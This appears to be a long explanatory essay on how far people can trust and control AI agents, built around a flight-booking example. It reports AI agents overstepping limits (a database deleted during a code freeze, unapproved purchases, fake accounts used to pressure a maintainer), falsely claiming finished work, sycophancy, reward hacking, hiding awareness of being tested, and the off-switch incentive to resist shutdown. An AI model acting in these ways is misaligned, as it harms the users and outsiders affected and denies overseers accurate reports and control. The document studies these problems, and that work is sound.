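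People who use an agent often read only its final answer, which tends to reveal even less than its reasoning. In *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, Young (2026) searched for hint-related words in about 10,500 cases from the same experiment. In 55% of them, the words appeared in the reasoning but not in the answer, and this share ranged from 20% for Qwen3.5-27B to 95% for Step-3.5-Flash. Overall, the words appeared in both in 32% of cases, in neither in 12%, and only in the answer in 0.5%.

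These figures are rough. The search words included "pattern" and "source", which can easily appear by chance in thousands of words of reasoning. The prompts also told models to select exactly one answer, so a short reply might have left out the hint along with any other explanation. Still, none of GPT-OSS-120B's 819 answers mentioned a hint, although its reasoning did in 93% of those cases. An agent that buys a ticket and replies "Done, you're on the 9:40" is similarly brief, and most passengers won't open the reasoning to find out more.

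The problem seems to persist in more advanced models. Anthropic reported in June 2026 that Claude Mythos 5 often showed signs of recognizing that it was being tested or graded, and that this didn't always appear in its written reasoning. The reasoning was also denser and contained more jargon than that of earlier models, which makes it harder to read even when it is faithful.

Incomplete reasoning can still help catch misbehavior. Young cites an argument by Baker and colleagues that a chain of thought can reveal unsafe behavior without mirroring the model's internal computation. If the agent writes that it will take the sponsored flight and describe it as the fastest, a reader has good evidence of a problem, but learns much less if the agent writes nothing of the kind.

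### Looking inside the model

Interpretability researchers look for the causes of a model's answer in its internal calculations. A language model converts its input into long lists of numbers and transforms them through many layers. Researchers can train a small program, called a probe, to recognize from these numbers whether the model is representing a particular concept, such as being tested. They can also break the numbers down into features, which are patterns that correspond to recognizable concepts, and trace how some features activate others as the model produces an answer.

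A model's explanation can justify its answer well without being a faithful account of how the model reached it. Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025) traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. The model made two calculations in parallel, one estimating the sum and the other working out its last digit. But when asked how it had reached 95, it described adding the ones and carrying the one, as children learn to do at school. It had presumably learned to explain addition from human writing, and had separately developed its own way of doing it.

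Probes can also show when a model reached its answer. Boppana and colleagues (2026), whose work Young summarizes, used them to show that models often settle on an answer early and then keep writing reasoning that is mainly a performance.

A concept can be present inside a model without affecting its answer, so researchers can test its influence by suppressing it and checking whether the model behaves differently. When Anthropic weakened Mythos 5's internal representation of being graded, the model communicated differently in programming tasks. This is evidence that the representation influences the model's behavior, even when its written reasoning doesn't mention being graded. Anthropic also found that when the model took reckless or destructive actions in pursuit of a user's goal, its internal activity indicated that it recognized them as transgressive.

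By 2026, researchers could detect some specific influences on a model and sometimes confirm that they were causes, but they were still far from fully explaining why an agent chose the 9:40. A probe finds only what researchers thought to look for. Tracing is more open-ended, but the 2025 paper reported that it gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts tested.

Someone without access to a model's internal states can run a crude version of the same experiment by removing the "recommended" label from the search results and letting the agent choose again. An inconsistent agent might change its choice even if the label had no influence, so the test needs several runs with the label and several without. A consumer organization could run the test on thousands of bookings, and would learn more about the label's influence than it could by asking the agent.

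### Whether explanations help people catch mistakes

An explanation can be faithful and still not help its reader. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2021), Bansal, Wu and colleagues had people classify reviews as positive or negative and answer questions from a law school admission test, with advice from an AI system that was about as accurate as they were. The advice improved their results. Explanations brought no further improvement but made people more likely to accept the advice, whether it was right or wrong. Vaccaro and colleagues likewise found no significant average benefit from explanations in the pooled experiments they analyzed.

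In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023) argue that such results arise because people weigh the effort of checking an answer against the benefit. If checking an explanation takes as much work as solving the problem, people will tend to ignore the explanation or take it on faith.

In five experiments, 731 people found their way through mazes with advice from a simulated AI. In difficult mazes, people who saw only the AI's answer often accepted it when it was wrong. People who also saw its proposed path drawn on the maze accepted fewer wrong answers, because following a line is much easier than solving a large maze. Explanations that took more effort to follow were less helpful. People also relied less on wrong advice when they could earn more money by being right.

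The passenger faces the same kind of trade-off as an agent deciding whether to ask a question. If a mistake is unlikely, repeating the whole search probably isn't worth the time, so a sensible passenger will skip it. But if the agent shows the airline's final price page with the bag fee marked, the passenger can check the price in a few seconds.

An agent's work can be hard to check even when users can see its plan. *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) studied 248 people using a language-model agent for six everyday tasks, including booking flights and paying credit card bills. The agent wrote a plan and then carried it out. The approach worked well when the plan was good and people were involved in carrying it out, but people too easily trusted plans that only looked plausible. Plans may be hard to check partly because they can leave out the detail where the mistake will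 occur. For example, "Select a suitable flight, then pay" doesn't specify the flight, so a user could approve the plan and the agent could still buy the wrong ticket.

A record of finished work can be just as hard to use. The 11 people in Ma and colleagues' study who submitted notebooks with label leakage had all the code, so they could see what the agent had done. But finding the error meant tracing individual measurements through that code, which is much slower than checking a price.

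### Explanations that persuade and explanations that permit checking

An explanation that would sound just as convincing if the agent were wrong can persuade users, but it doesn't help them check the agent's decision. For that, a mistake has to be visible in the explanation. For example, a passenger might set a $400 limit for a flight. The agent could say "The 9:40 offers the best balance of price and convenience" about almost any flight. If it says "The seat is $385 and the bag is $40, so the total is $425", the passenger can notice that the purchase exceeds the limit, even if the agent hasn't.

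Persuasion is sometimes appropriate. Rosenfeld and Richardson note that a system that makes recommendations will probably need to persuade people to act, and a passenger who keeps rejecting good flights might benefit from some persuasion. But a language model can write a persuasive case for nearly anything, including a mistake, so judging explanations by user satisfaction may well select for persuasion. Wright and colleagues used a better method, which was to include wrong suggestions and count how many people accepted.

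An explanation can be checkable even if it doesn't accurately describe how the agent made its choice. For example, a passenger whose agent picks a flight can compare the price and arrival time it gives with the airline's website. For a single booking, a checkable explanation is often enough, and it's much easier to provide than an accurate account of a language model's internal workings.

Faithful explanations matter more over many bookings. A passenger who knows that the agent puts arrival time first can predict what it will choose next month. A false reason leads to bad predictions and can hide a bias that no single booking reveals. Suppose the agent favors one airline whenever two flights are nearly equal. Each choice will have a justification that holds up when checked, but the passenger could still overpay by $15 a trip for years.

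Checking an agent's claims is a poor way to find what it left out. A passenger can confirm that the 9:40 flight costs $385 and still not learn about a $310 flight that the agent never listed. Showing the rejected options helps only if the list is complete, so an occasional independent search is still worthwhile. It is most useful before the agent pays, while the passenger can still choose another flight.

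## Directability: limiting, correcting and stopping an agent

An agent is directable if people can limit, redirect, correct or stop it while it works. For example, finding a cheaper flight that the agent missed helps a passenger only if the agent will change its plan.

An agent can be directable without obeying every order. If the passenger says to cancel the 9:40, the agent might reply that the ticket is nonrefundable and the next flight lands after the meeting. That objection is useful, but if the passenger repeats the instruction, a directable agent cancels. An agent that refuses to write a false insurance claim about lost luggage is still directable if the passenger can stop it or give it other work. If it keeps buying tickets after the passenger says to stop, the passenger has lost control of it.

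An obedient agent can be harder for its user to control, because other people can give it orders too. A tester of the personal agent Instinct used a new email account to send instructions to their own inbox, and the agent followed them. The case appears in Wajo's *Trust and Task Completion in the World of Consumer AI Agents* (2026), a blog post by a company that makes a competing agent.

### The usual controls

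| Control | In the rebooking case | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Standing limit | No charge above $400 without approval | The user has to foresee what needs a limit |
| Approval of a plan | The passenger agrees to "find a flight that lands by noon, then pay" | The plan may omit the detail that goes wrong |
| Approval of single actions | The passenger confirms the flight and price before payment | Frequent requests take time, and people may stop reading them |
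| Interruption | The passenger presses "stop" when the client calls off the meeting | Somebody has to be watching |
| Undoing | The passenger cancels during the free cancellation period | Some actions are permanent |

Stopping an agent isn't always safe. If it has given up the passenger's old seat but hasn't bought the new one, halting it leaves the passenger with no seat. The agent should either secure the new seat first or warn the passenger what stopping would leave unfinished. An agent can also act too quickly for anyone to interrupt it, for example by paying two seconds after choosing a flight. A short delay before payment would help, much as some email programs hold a message for a few seconds in case the sender regrets it.

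### Two agents that overstepped

In July 2025, the software entrepreneur Jason Lemkin reported that a programming agent from Replit had deleted a live database with records on more than 1,200 executives. Lemkin had declared a code freeze and repeatedly told the agent to change nothing without permission. The agent also wrongly told Lemkin that the data could not be restored. Replit's chief executive said that such a deletion should never be possible, and the company began separating development databases from live ones.

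Earlier that year, the Washington Post columnist Geoffrey Fowler asked Operator, an OpenAI agent that used a web browser, to find cheap eggs. It bought a dozen for $31.43, including delivery, without asking him. OpenAI had designed Operator to request confirmation before placing an order.

In both cases, the control depended on the model's own behavior. Lemkin's freeze was an instruction, and Operator's request for confirmation relied on the model recognizing that it was about to make a purchase. Without access to the live database, Lemkin's agent couldn't have deleted the data, however badly it misread the instruction. Lemkin was also lucky that the deletion could be undone.

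Similar reports continued in 2026. Wajo describes a user who let Meta's Muse handle a Facebook Marketplace listing for a day. Muse gave a buyer the user's home address and agreed to a price the user had never approved. The user found out after the buyer had left, too late to stop the agent. Wajo has an interest in collecting its rivals' mistakes. A few anecdotes can't show how common these mistakes are, but they do show that the problem persisted after Operator.

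### Whether people use the controls

Requiring approval for every action may protect users less than it seems to. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, requires it by default, and users approve 93% of its requests, according to Resilient Cyber's *The Human in the Loop Illusion*. The blog gu-log (2026) concludes that manual approval is "security theater" in practice.

The 93% approval rate alone doesn't establish that people have stopped reading the requests, because a careful reader would also approve 93% of them if that many were harmless. The share of harmful requests that people approve would be more informative. Researchers could measure it by planting some, as Wright and colleagues did with wrong route suggestions. Still, it's plausible that people stop reading when the answer is nearly always yes.

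Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that people with fewer than 50 sessions of Claude Code let it run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions. The share was over 40% among people with 750 sessions. But experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns (stretches of work between the user's messages), compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions.

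Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each action in advance to monitoring the agent and intervening when necessary. That is plausible, but people who approve every action can redirect the agent by refusing, so they rarely need to interrupt it. The interruption rate could therefore rise when they stop approving each action, even if they don't watch the agent more closely. The rate also doesn't show whether people interrupted at the right moments. People most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or corrections (32% of interruptions). Another 17% occurred because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much.

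Long tasks make monitoring harder because few people will watch a screen for 45 minutes. The typical turn lasted about 45 seconds, but the 99.9th percentile rose from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026. The agent also limited itself by stopping to consult the user, and on complex tasks it did this more often than users interrupted it. Most of these stops were to offer a choice, gather information or resolve a doubt about the request, and 11% were to get approval for an action.

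Anthropic also examined nearly a million individual actions by agents that its customers had built on its models. About 73% appeared to have some human involvement, and only 0.8% appeared to be irreversible actions, such as sending an email to a customer. If an agent asked for approval only before irreversible actions, its user would see about one request for every 125 actions, few enough to read. The share of irreversible actions would probably be higher for an agent that books travel, since almost half of the actions in the sample were software engineering. Claude classified the actions, often without seeing the rest of the system, so it may have missed some irreversible ones.

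A second AI model can approve actions instead, as in Claude Code's "auto mode". Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about language models, considers this better than constantly asking people for approval, but notes that it would still have failed to prevent the action in 11% of cases. He worries more about instructions that strangers hide in the content an agent reads.

### Overstepping and giving up

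An agent could avoid acting without permission by refusing to do anything, so a fair test has to measure both overstepping and unfinished work. In *Trust and Task Completion in the World of Consumer AI Agents*, the paper behind Wajo's post, Olieslagers, Pujol and colleagues (2026) measured both in a simulated world of businesses and people that reply to the agent. They work for Wajo and tested its assistant, Fo, among other systems.

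The test has 104 errands with realistic setbacks, such as a discount that appears only on the cart page. Another 60 tasks contain traps. In one, the user says to "see what Dana thinks" about a draft the user hasn't approved for sending, so the agent should ask first. Each trap has a matching control in which the agent should act, for example because the user has agreed to send the draft. A simulated user answers the agent's questions, and each system attempts every task three times. Programs check what the businesses recorded and what arrived in each inbox, and language models judge whatever those checks can't settle.

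Three of the systems were ordinary models with tools and a one-sentence instruction. The researchers also tested OpenClaw, a popular open-source assistant, and Fo, both with and without its guardrails, which are checks that can hold or edit a message before it is sent.

| System | Errands completed | Trap runs without a violation | Controls passed | User's replies per run on trap tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
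| GLM 5.3 Flash | 50% | 59% | 95% | 0.50 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 51% | 72% | 94% | 0.23 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 64% | 75% | 94% | 0.42 |
| OpenClaw | 42% | 74% | 92% | Not recorded |
| Fo without guardrails | 70% | 88% | 93% | 0.77 |
| Fo | 71% | 94% | 91% | 0.82 |

An agent can overstep its limits less often without completing fewer tasks. Of the three ordinary models, Claude Opus 5.5 completed the most errands and committed the fewest violations. Adding guardrails to Fo reduced its violations without reducing the number of errands it completed.

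These safeguards can also hinder tasks that the user wants done. Fo passed slightly fewer controls, where the answer is always yes, than the ordinary models did, and its user had to reply 0.42 times per run on them, compared with 0.06 to 0.19 times for the ordinary models. Most of the messages that the privacy guardrail changed lost a detail that the user had asked to share, such as their travel dates. Wajo reports that only 6% of Fo's errands ended in a mistake, compared with 11–24% for the ordinary models, but Fo neither completed nor got wrong roughly another 23%, often because it had stopped to confirm something.

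The guardrails didn't improve the agent's judgment. With them on, Fo still tried to send much the same unrequested emails, including one to a landlord the user was only complaining about. The guardrail held that email so the user could reject it. Where no guardrail applied, such as when somebody proposed a meeting, Fo committed its user as readily as it did without guardrails.

Fo's lead over its competitors deserves some skepticism, because the same company chose the traps and built Fo to avoid that kind of mistake. Olieslagers and colleagues also sorted the violations themselves, and judged none of the ten flagged by the graders for Fo to be a clear harm. OpenClaw lacked some of Fo's tools, which accounts for part of its low completion rate. The comparison of Fo with and without guardrails is more informative, since everything else was the same. But the simulated user always replied, which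 a real user may not do.

### Authority that grows with a record

An agent can also start with little authority and gain more as it proves reliable. Utah is trying this with medical prescriptions. In a one-year pilot, an AI system from Nolla Health can issue initial acne prescriptions to adults in the state without an office visit (*Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions*, ASCO AI in Oncology, 2026).

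For the first 100 patients, a physician reviews and approves each prescription before the patient receives it. In the second stage, which runs to 500 patients, the system issues prescriptions on its own and a physician reviews them afterward, each day. After that, physicians review a sample each week. At every stage, the system chooses only from preapproved topical treatments and doesn't handle severe acne.

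The second stage is the biggest change, because from then on physicians can only correct mistakes, not prevent them. This is easier to accept for an acne cream than for a heart drug, since using the wrong cream for a day rarely does lasting damage. The weekly samples are an even weaker safeguard. If physicians checked one prescription in ten, for example, a rare error would have a 90% chance of escaping review each time it occurred.

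A hundred patients are also too few to reveal rare errors. Even if the physicians found no errors, the true error rate could plausibly be as high as 3%. If they found none in five hundred patients, that upper limit would fall to about 0.6%.

Moving to the next stage should depend on how well the system has performed as well as how many patients it has seen. A related Utah pilot sets both conditions for an AI system from the company Legion that renews existing psychiatric prescriptions. According to the Utah Department of Commerce, physicians must agree with more than 98% of its first 250 decisions, which they review in advance, and more than 99% of the next 1,000, which they review afterward. Monthly reviews of random samples follow.

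The second threshold is much harder to pass by luck than the first. A system with a true agreement rate of 97% would have about a 13% chance of passing the first stage, but almost no chance of passing the second. Nolla says clinicians agreed with more than 96% of its system's recommendations in real cases. That would fall short of Legion's thresholds, although choosing a new treatment leaves more room for reasonable disagreement than renewing an old one.

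Someone also has to decide whether the record is good enough, and experts may disagree. Hooper Lundy's *Utah Medical Board Challenges State's Regulatory Sandbox Program* reports that in April 2026, Utah's medical licensing board strongly recommended suspending an earlier pilot, in which an AI from the company Doctronic renews common prescriptions. The state's reply, Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), says that 11 of the board's 14 members signed the letter making this recommendation. Nolla's pilot also raises the legal question of whether federal requirements apply. Sara Gerke, a law professor, told ASCO AI in Oncology that a state can waive its own requirements but not federal ones, and that the system might count as a medical device.

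A consumer agent could earn authority in the same way. The passenger might approve every booking for a month, then only those above $200, and later just read the receipts. The agent's record would apply only to bookings like those the passenger had checked. After a major update, the agent should return to an earlier stage.

### The off-switch game

All of these controls depend on the agent not working around them. An agent pursuing a goal has a reason to resist being turned off if that would prevent it from reaching the goal, even if it has no survival instinct. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) uses a simple model to work out when an agent would have a reason to leave its off switch alone.

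In the game, the agent's goal is to do what is best for a person, but it isn't certain what that is. Given a possible action, it can act immediately without asking the person. It can switch itself off, which is worth 0. Or it can defer by proposing the action and letting the person either allow it or switch the agent off.

Suppose the agent thinks an action has a 60% chance of being worth +10 to the person and a 40% chance of being worth −20. Acting immediately is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2 on average. If the agent defers to the person, and the person always judges correctly, they will allow the action when it is good and block it when it is bad, so deferring is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6 on average. Deferring is therefore the agent's best option, even though the person may switch it off.

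Now suppose the person makes the wrong decision at rate e, whether the action is good or bad. They allow a good action with probability 1 − e and a bad one with probability e, so the value of deferring is

0.6 × (1 − e) × 10 − 0.4 × e × 20 = 6 − 14e

Deferring is better than switching off as long as e is below about 0.43. But if the agent is 90% sure that the action is good, acting is worth 7 and deferring is worth 9 − 11e, so the agent gains from deferring only if e is below about 0.18.

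| Agent's confidence that the action is good | Value of acting | Value of deferring | Deferring is best if e is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | −2 | 6 − 14e | 0.43 |
| 90% | 7 | 9 − 11e | 0.18 |
| 99% | 9.7 | 9.9 − 10.1e | 0.02 |

An agent that is 99% sure will accept correction only from someone who is almost never wrong, and one that is completely sure gains nothing from correction, even by a perfect judge.

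Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved the general version. With a perfectly rational person, deferring is never worse than the alternatives, and it is strictly better whenever the agent thinks the action could be either good or bad. The reasoning is the same as for the value of asking a question, because the person's decision tells the agent whether the action is good. They also derived a formula for a less rational person, assuming that the agent's belief about the action's value follows a bell curve:

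advantage of deferring = σ²s − |μ|c

Here μ is the value the agent expects the action to have, and σ² is the variance of its belief, which measures how unsure it is. c is the chance that the person overrules the agent's best guess, and s is how sharply, on average, the person's willingness to allow an action rises with its value. The second term is the loss the agent would expect if the off switch were triggered at random. The agent gains by deferring when its uncertainty and the person's discernment are together large enough to outweigh that loss.

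Sometimes an agent should ignore the person. In an example from Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool shouldn't give the toddler an off switch. But an overconfident agent might treat a competent adult the same way.

Designers can't solve this simply by making agents extremely unsure of themselves, because an agent that is more uncertain than the evidence warrants chooses worse actions. In the simulations, this loss grew with the number of actions the agent had to choose from.

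### Objections to the game

The result depends on the agent aiming to do what is best for the person. An agent with a different goal, such as earning commissions, has no reason to treat the person's veto as useful information. Even an agent with the right aim may be confidently wrong if its designer gave it a mistaken idea of what people value.

The game also makes the person the agent's only source of information about what is good. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues concede that an agent with other sources might disable its switch, learn what it needs and then decide for itself. A related objection, known as the problem of fully updated deference, is that an agent that defers because it is uncertain about what people want will have little reason to defer once it has learned all it can. This seems to be the most serious objection, because the incentive to defer could fade as agents become better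 informed, which is when control over them matters most.

People and agents also have different information, and *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) adds this difference to the model. A perfectly rational passenger might veto a flight because they haven't heard that a strike will cancel the alternatives. Given the agent's information, that veto is a mistake, and many such mistakes amount to a high e. The obvious remedy is for the agent to share its information before asking for a decision.

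Other assumptions matter less. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) calls the original game's bell-curve belief and pattern of human error typically unrealistic, and works out what the agent would do under any beliefs and any pattern of error. The game also has only one decision and no penalty for waiting, whereas in practice a seat can sell out while the agent waits for an answer.

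Unlike the agent in the game, a language model has no explicit list of possible human preferences with a probability for each, so the theorem can't guarantee how today's agents will behave. But the theorem does show a danger in any agent that accepts correction only when it calculates that correction is worthwhile.

### Rules before results

Developers can instead try to make acceptance of human control unconditional. Microsoft published a draft code of conduct for its AI models on September 14, 2026 (Gibson, 2026, *Microsoft sets out humanist AI code*). Mustafa Suleyman, who heads Microsoft AI, described it as a constitution of sorts for future models (Reuters, 2026, *Microsoft Drafts Code Of Conduct To Keep Its AI Under Human Control*). The company intends it to guide development from 2027 (Revell, 2026, *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount*), so nobody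 can yet say how well models will follow it.

Microsoft AI's *Humanist AI Code of Conduct* ranks human control above capability, autonomy and finishing the task. A model must accept shutdown, and it must fail at a task rather than break or work around the rules. Under this ranking, Replit's agent should have left its work unfinished during the freeze, and Operator should have stopped without buying the eggs.

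With the numbers from the off-switch game, the ordering can lower the expected payoff. Suppose the agent is right to be 90% sure of success, and the person misjudges 30% of proposals. Acting is worth 7 on average, while accepting the person's decision is worth 9 − 11 × 0.3 = 5.7, so the ordering loses 1.3. But if the agent is overconfident and the true chance is 60%, acting is worth −2 and accepting the decision is worth 6 − 14 × 0.3 = 1.8, so the ordering gains 3.8. Since agents often overestimate their chances of success by a wide margin, the ordering seems a reasonable precaution.

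Putting the rules first is least attractive when a rule doesn't fit the situation. Suppose the spending limit is $400, the last flight of the day costs $405, and the passenger can't be reached. A human assistant would probably spend the extra $5 and explain later. An agent that puts the rules first leaves the passenger to pay for a hotel and miss the meeting. In a medical or security emergency, doing nothing could be far worse. After such failures, people may also loosen the rules too much, for example by switching off approvals altogether, and end up with less control than a more flexible agent would have given them.

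Letting the agent decide when an exception is justified relies on the same judgment the rule was meant to guard against. An agent that overspends by $5 for a good reason may also be wrongly persuaded to overspend by $500, and a stranger can get it to break a rule by inventing an emergency. The passenger is better placed to write the exception in advance: "Ask before spending more than $400, but if you can't reach me and it's the last flight, go up to $450." Failing to book also does less harm if the agent places a free hold on the $405 seat and messages the passenger while there is still time to reply.

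## Honesty and loyalty to the user

An agent can behave consistently, show its plan and stop on command, and still be a bad partner if it misleads the user. Suppose it tells a passenger that it compared every flight to the destination, when it opened only the first page of results. The passenger could have stopped it at any point but had no reason to.

An honest agent doesn't say things that its own information contradicts, or create a false impression by leaving things out. An agent that misreads a fare rule and passes on the mistake isn't being dishonest. A loyal agent acts in its user's interests even when its maker or someone else would gain from a different choice. Honesty and loyalty are close to what Mayer and colleagues call integrity and benevolence. An agent can be honest without being loyal, as when it discloses that its maker earns $12 on a booking and then picks the worse flight,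 or loyal without being honest, as when it lies about a death in the family to get its user a refund.

Sycophancy means telling people what they want to hear instead of what is true or useful. It's easy to mistake for loyalty. If a passenger writes "35 minutes is plenty for the connection, right?", a sycophantic agent agrees, and the passenger misses the connecting flight. Reward hacking means satisfying the measure of success without doing the task. For example, an agent asked to write a program that sorts numbers might write one that just returns stored answers to the tests.

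### How training can produce flattery and cheating

Developers can cause both problems without intending either. To make a model helpful, they show people pairs of answers and ask which is better. They train a second model, the reward model, to predict these choices, then adjust the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. Accuracy affects this process only through the raters' judgment. Raters mostly prefer correct answers, but they can't check everything, and they may slightly favor an answer that agrees with them. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) attributes models' tendency to agree with users to training on what evaluators prefer.

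A slight preference can become a strong habit. Suppose that when two answers are otherwise equally good, raters choose the more agreeable one 55% of the time. A standard reward model turns this into a score gap of ln(0.55/0.45), or about 0.2. The usual training method rewards high scores but penalizes the model for drifting from its earlier behavior. If training runs to its theoretical limit, then

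new odds of agreeing = old odds × e^(score gap ÷ β)

where β is the strength of the penalty. If the odds start out even and β is 0.05, they rise to about 55 to 1, so the model agrees 98% of the time. Real training may stop well short of this limit, and developers can train raters to mark flattery down.

The phrasing of a user's input also affects how sycophantic a model is, according to an April 2026 finding in UK AISI's *Updates on AISI's work*. The finding comes from *Ask Don't Tell*, whose title suggests that the passenger would do better to ask "How long do I need for this connection?"

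Training a model on test scores can lead to reward hacking. Suppose a model makes 100 attempts at a hard programming problem. Five solve it, ten pass by exploiting a flaw in the tests, and the rest fail. All 15 passes earn the same reward, so two-thirds of the total reward goes to cheating. On an easy problem, where 80 attempts succeed and ten exploit a flaw in the tests, only one-ninth of the reward goes to cheating.

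*Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos et al., 2026) applies similar reasoning to false reports. Doing a hard or tedious task takes far more work than claiming to have done it. If graders see only the final message, they may reward the claim, and may even rate an honest "I read half the files" below a false "I read everything". Alternatively, the training tasks may have been so easy that the model always did the work it reported, so training never taught it the difference between finishing a task and claiming to have finished it. The paper doesn't test either explanation, but it notes that OpenAI blamed false claims by its model o3 on graders that rewarded successful-looking attempts.

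### Agents that report work they haven't done

Smyth and colleagues asked agents to review sets of files, for example to decide whether a payments service was ready for release. In 68% of 1,140 runs, the agent left at least one file completely unread, although each set fit within every model's input limit. The scoring was lenient, since a file counted as read if the agent saw a single distinctive line of it.

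| Model | Runs in which the agent read something from every file | Of the other runs: admitted the gap | Didn't mention it | Falsely claimed a complete review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 39% | 41% | 0% | 59% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 47% | 25% | 2% | 74% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 41% | 5% | 37% | 58% |
| Grok 4.6 | 18% | 24% | 66% | 10% |
| GLM-5.3 | 40% | 35% | 13% | 52% |
| All 12 models | 32% | 20% | 28% | 53% |

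The agents also encouraged unwarranted trust when they falsely claimed that a review was complete. Those reviews missed 58% of the defects that Smyth and colleagues had planted in the files, compared with 32% for reviews in which the agent had looked at every file. When an agent admitted a gap, its review missed even more, 77%, but readers knew that somebody still had to check what the agent hadn't.

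These rates come from only five scenarios, which the researchers designed to be demanding after simpler ones failed to produce the behavior. They don't show how likely an agent is to misreport an ordinary task. The results are still good evidence of dishonesty rather than error, because each agent had access to a record of what it had opened when it wrote its report.

A broader measure is how often agents report success on failed tasks, whether or not they believe they succeeded. Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, calls this "false success". On a set of tasks using personal apps, it accounted for 76% of failures among agents that explicitly signal when they are done. Some agents looked at the data, changed nothing, and then said they had finished. False success was more common on easier tasks, which is some evidence against the idea that agents misreport mainly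 when the work is hard. Agents may also skip work because it looks trivial.

### Whose agent it is

An agent usually answers to the company that developed the model, the business that built a product with it (the deployer) and the user. Developers publish documents on how their models should rank these parties. OpenAI's Model Spec, in its 2025 versions, puts OpenAI's own rules first, then the deployer's instructions, then the user's. Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, has Claude trust the three parties in roughly the same order but reserves some protections for users. A deployer may restrict what Claude does for users but may not make it work against them.

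The user ranks last when instructions conflict. A travel company, for example, needs to be able to stop its booking agent from writing essays, even if a user asks for one. The ranking doesn't determine whose interests the agent should serve when nobody has given an instruction.

Suppose a booking site pays the agent's maker a commission and charges $385 for a seat that costs $370 on the airline's own site. Both documents reject the developer's revenue as a reason for advising a user one way or another, so the agent should book the seat for $370. Disclosing the commission wouldn't excuse booking it at the higher price. A better standard is that the agent would make the same booking without the commission. Even a loyal model can fail this standard if the deployer gives it a search tool that lists only sites that pay commissions, because it can then choose only the best option among those sites.

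Suppose the passenger's employer provides the agent and tells it to buy the cheapest fare, but the passenger wants a direct flight to get home before a child's bedtime. The agent should respect the limit because it's the employer's money. It should also tell the passenger that a direct flight exists and that company policy rules it out, since the passenger may want to pay the difference. The employer can limit the agent's help, but hiding the flight would mislead the passenger. It would be worse if the employer told the agent to search the passenger's email for signs of job hunting. The passenger gave the agent access to the account to rebook a flight, and the employer would be using that access against them. In some places an employer may legally read work email, so the passenger should know before connecting the account that the agent also answers to the employer.

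Finally, suppose the passenger asks the agent to tell the airline, falsely, that a relative has died to get a fee waived. Here loyalty and honesty conflict directly. Under Anthropic's constitution, Claude should be honest with people it deals with on a user's behalf, but it needn't represent those people's interests. The agent can therefore refuse to invent a death and still argue hard for a waiver, pointing out that the airline cancelled the flight. It also doesn't have to volunteer that the passenger would pay the fee if pressed.

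Some people would prefer an agent that lies to an airline for them, as plenty of human assistants would. One practical objection is that airlines would soon stop believing agents, which would hurt honest passengers too. A model trained to deceive outsiders might also deceive its user. People fairly often manage to do the first without the second, but bad habits in models can spread. Smyth and colleagues cite research by MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025) in which reward hacking learned in programming led to much broader misbehavior.

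An agent can also mistreat outsiders without anyone asking it to. Anthropic recounts how an autonomous agent published a personal attack on a software maintainer who had rejected its contribution, to pressure the maintainer into changing the decision.

### The July test

The most closely studied case of this kind happened in July 2026, when the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates AI models, tested Claude Mythos 5. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), AISI asked the model to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated computer network. AISI had deliberately left internet access on, and the model ran without the cyber safeguards that Anthropic applies to its generally available models. In nine of 43 runs, the model took actions outside the test that affected real people and organizations.

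In the worst run, the model tried to get malicious code into a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it, but the maintainer refused. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) states that the incident caused no real-world harm. Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026) reports that Anthropic called the conduct "a severe form of dishonesty". The task instructions had mistakenly ruled out the intended solution, and the model turned to outsiders only after permitted methods had failed.

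In its reasoning, the model treated the maintainer as a simulated character in the exercise. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, tested whether this was an honest mistake. They replayed the run from just before the attack, using simulated tools, and added to the model's notes up to 16 pieces of evidence that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test. Once the notes included about four of these, the model usually said, when asked separately, that an attack would be out of bounds and would harm a real person. But when they let it continue the task, it attacked in every replay they observed, even with all 16 pieces of evidence.

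Järviniemi and colleagues suspect "motivated reasoning", in which the desired conclusion shapes how the model reads the evidence. Every clearly invalid argument they found favored the conclusion that let the model continue. For example, the model inferred that the project's maintainer was an AI because the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, though many human programmers use such assistants.

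An explicit prohibition worked much better than evidence. When the notes also contained a section telling the model not to attack, it attacked in only three of 25 replays, though that is still a lot given a direct order. Timing also seems to matter. Bot Mutiny reports that in Anthropic's own replays from early points, the model began the attack 83% of the time, but only 13% of the time after Anthropic edited its earlier reasoning to mention possible harm to real people. Once the attack was well under way, a similar edit hardly helped, and the model stopped in only 5% of replays. This gives ordinary users a reason to state firm limits at the start instead of relying on the agent to notice a problem halfway through.

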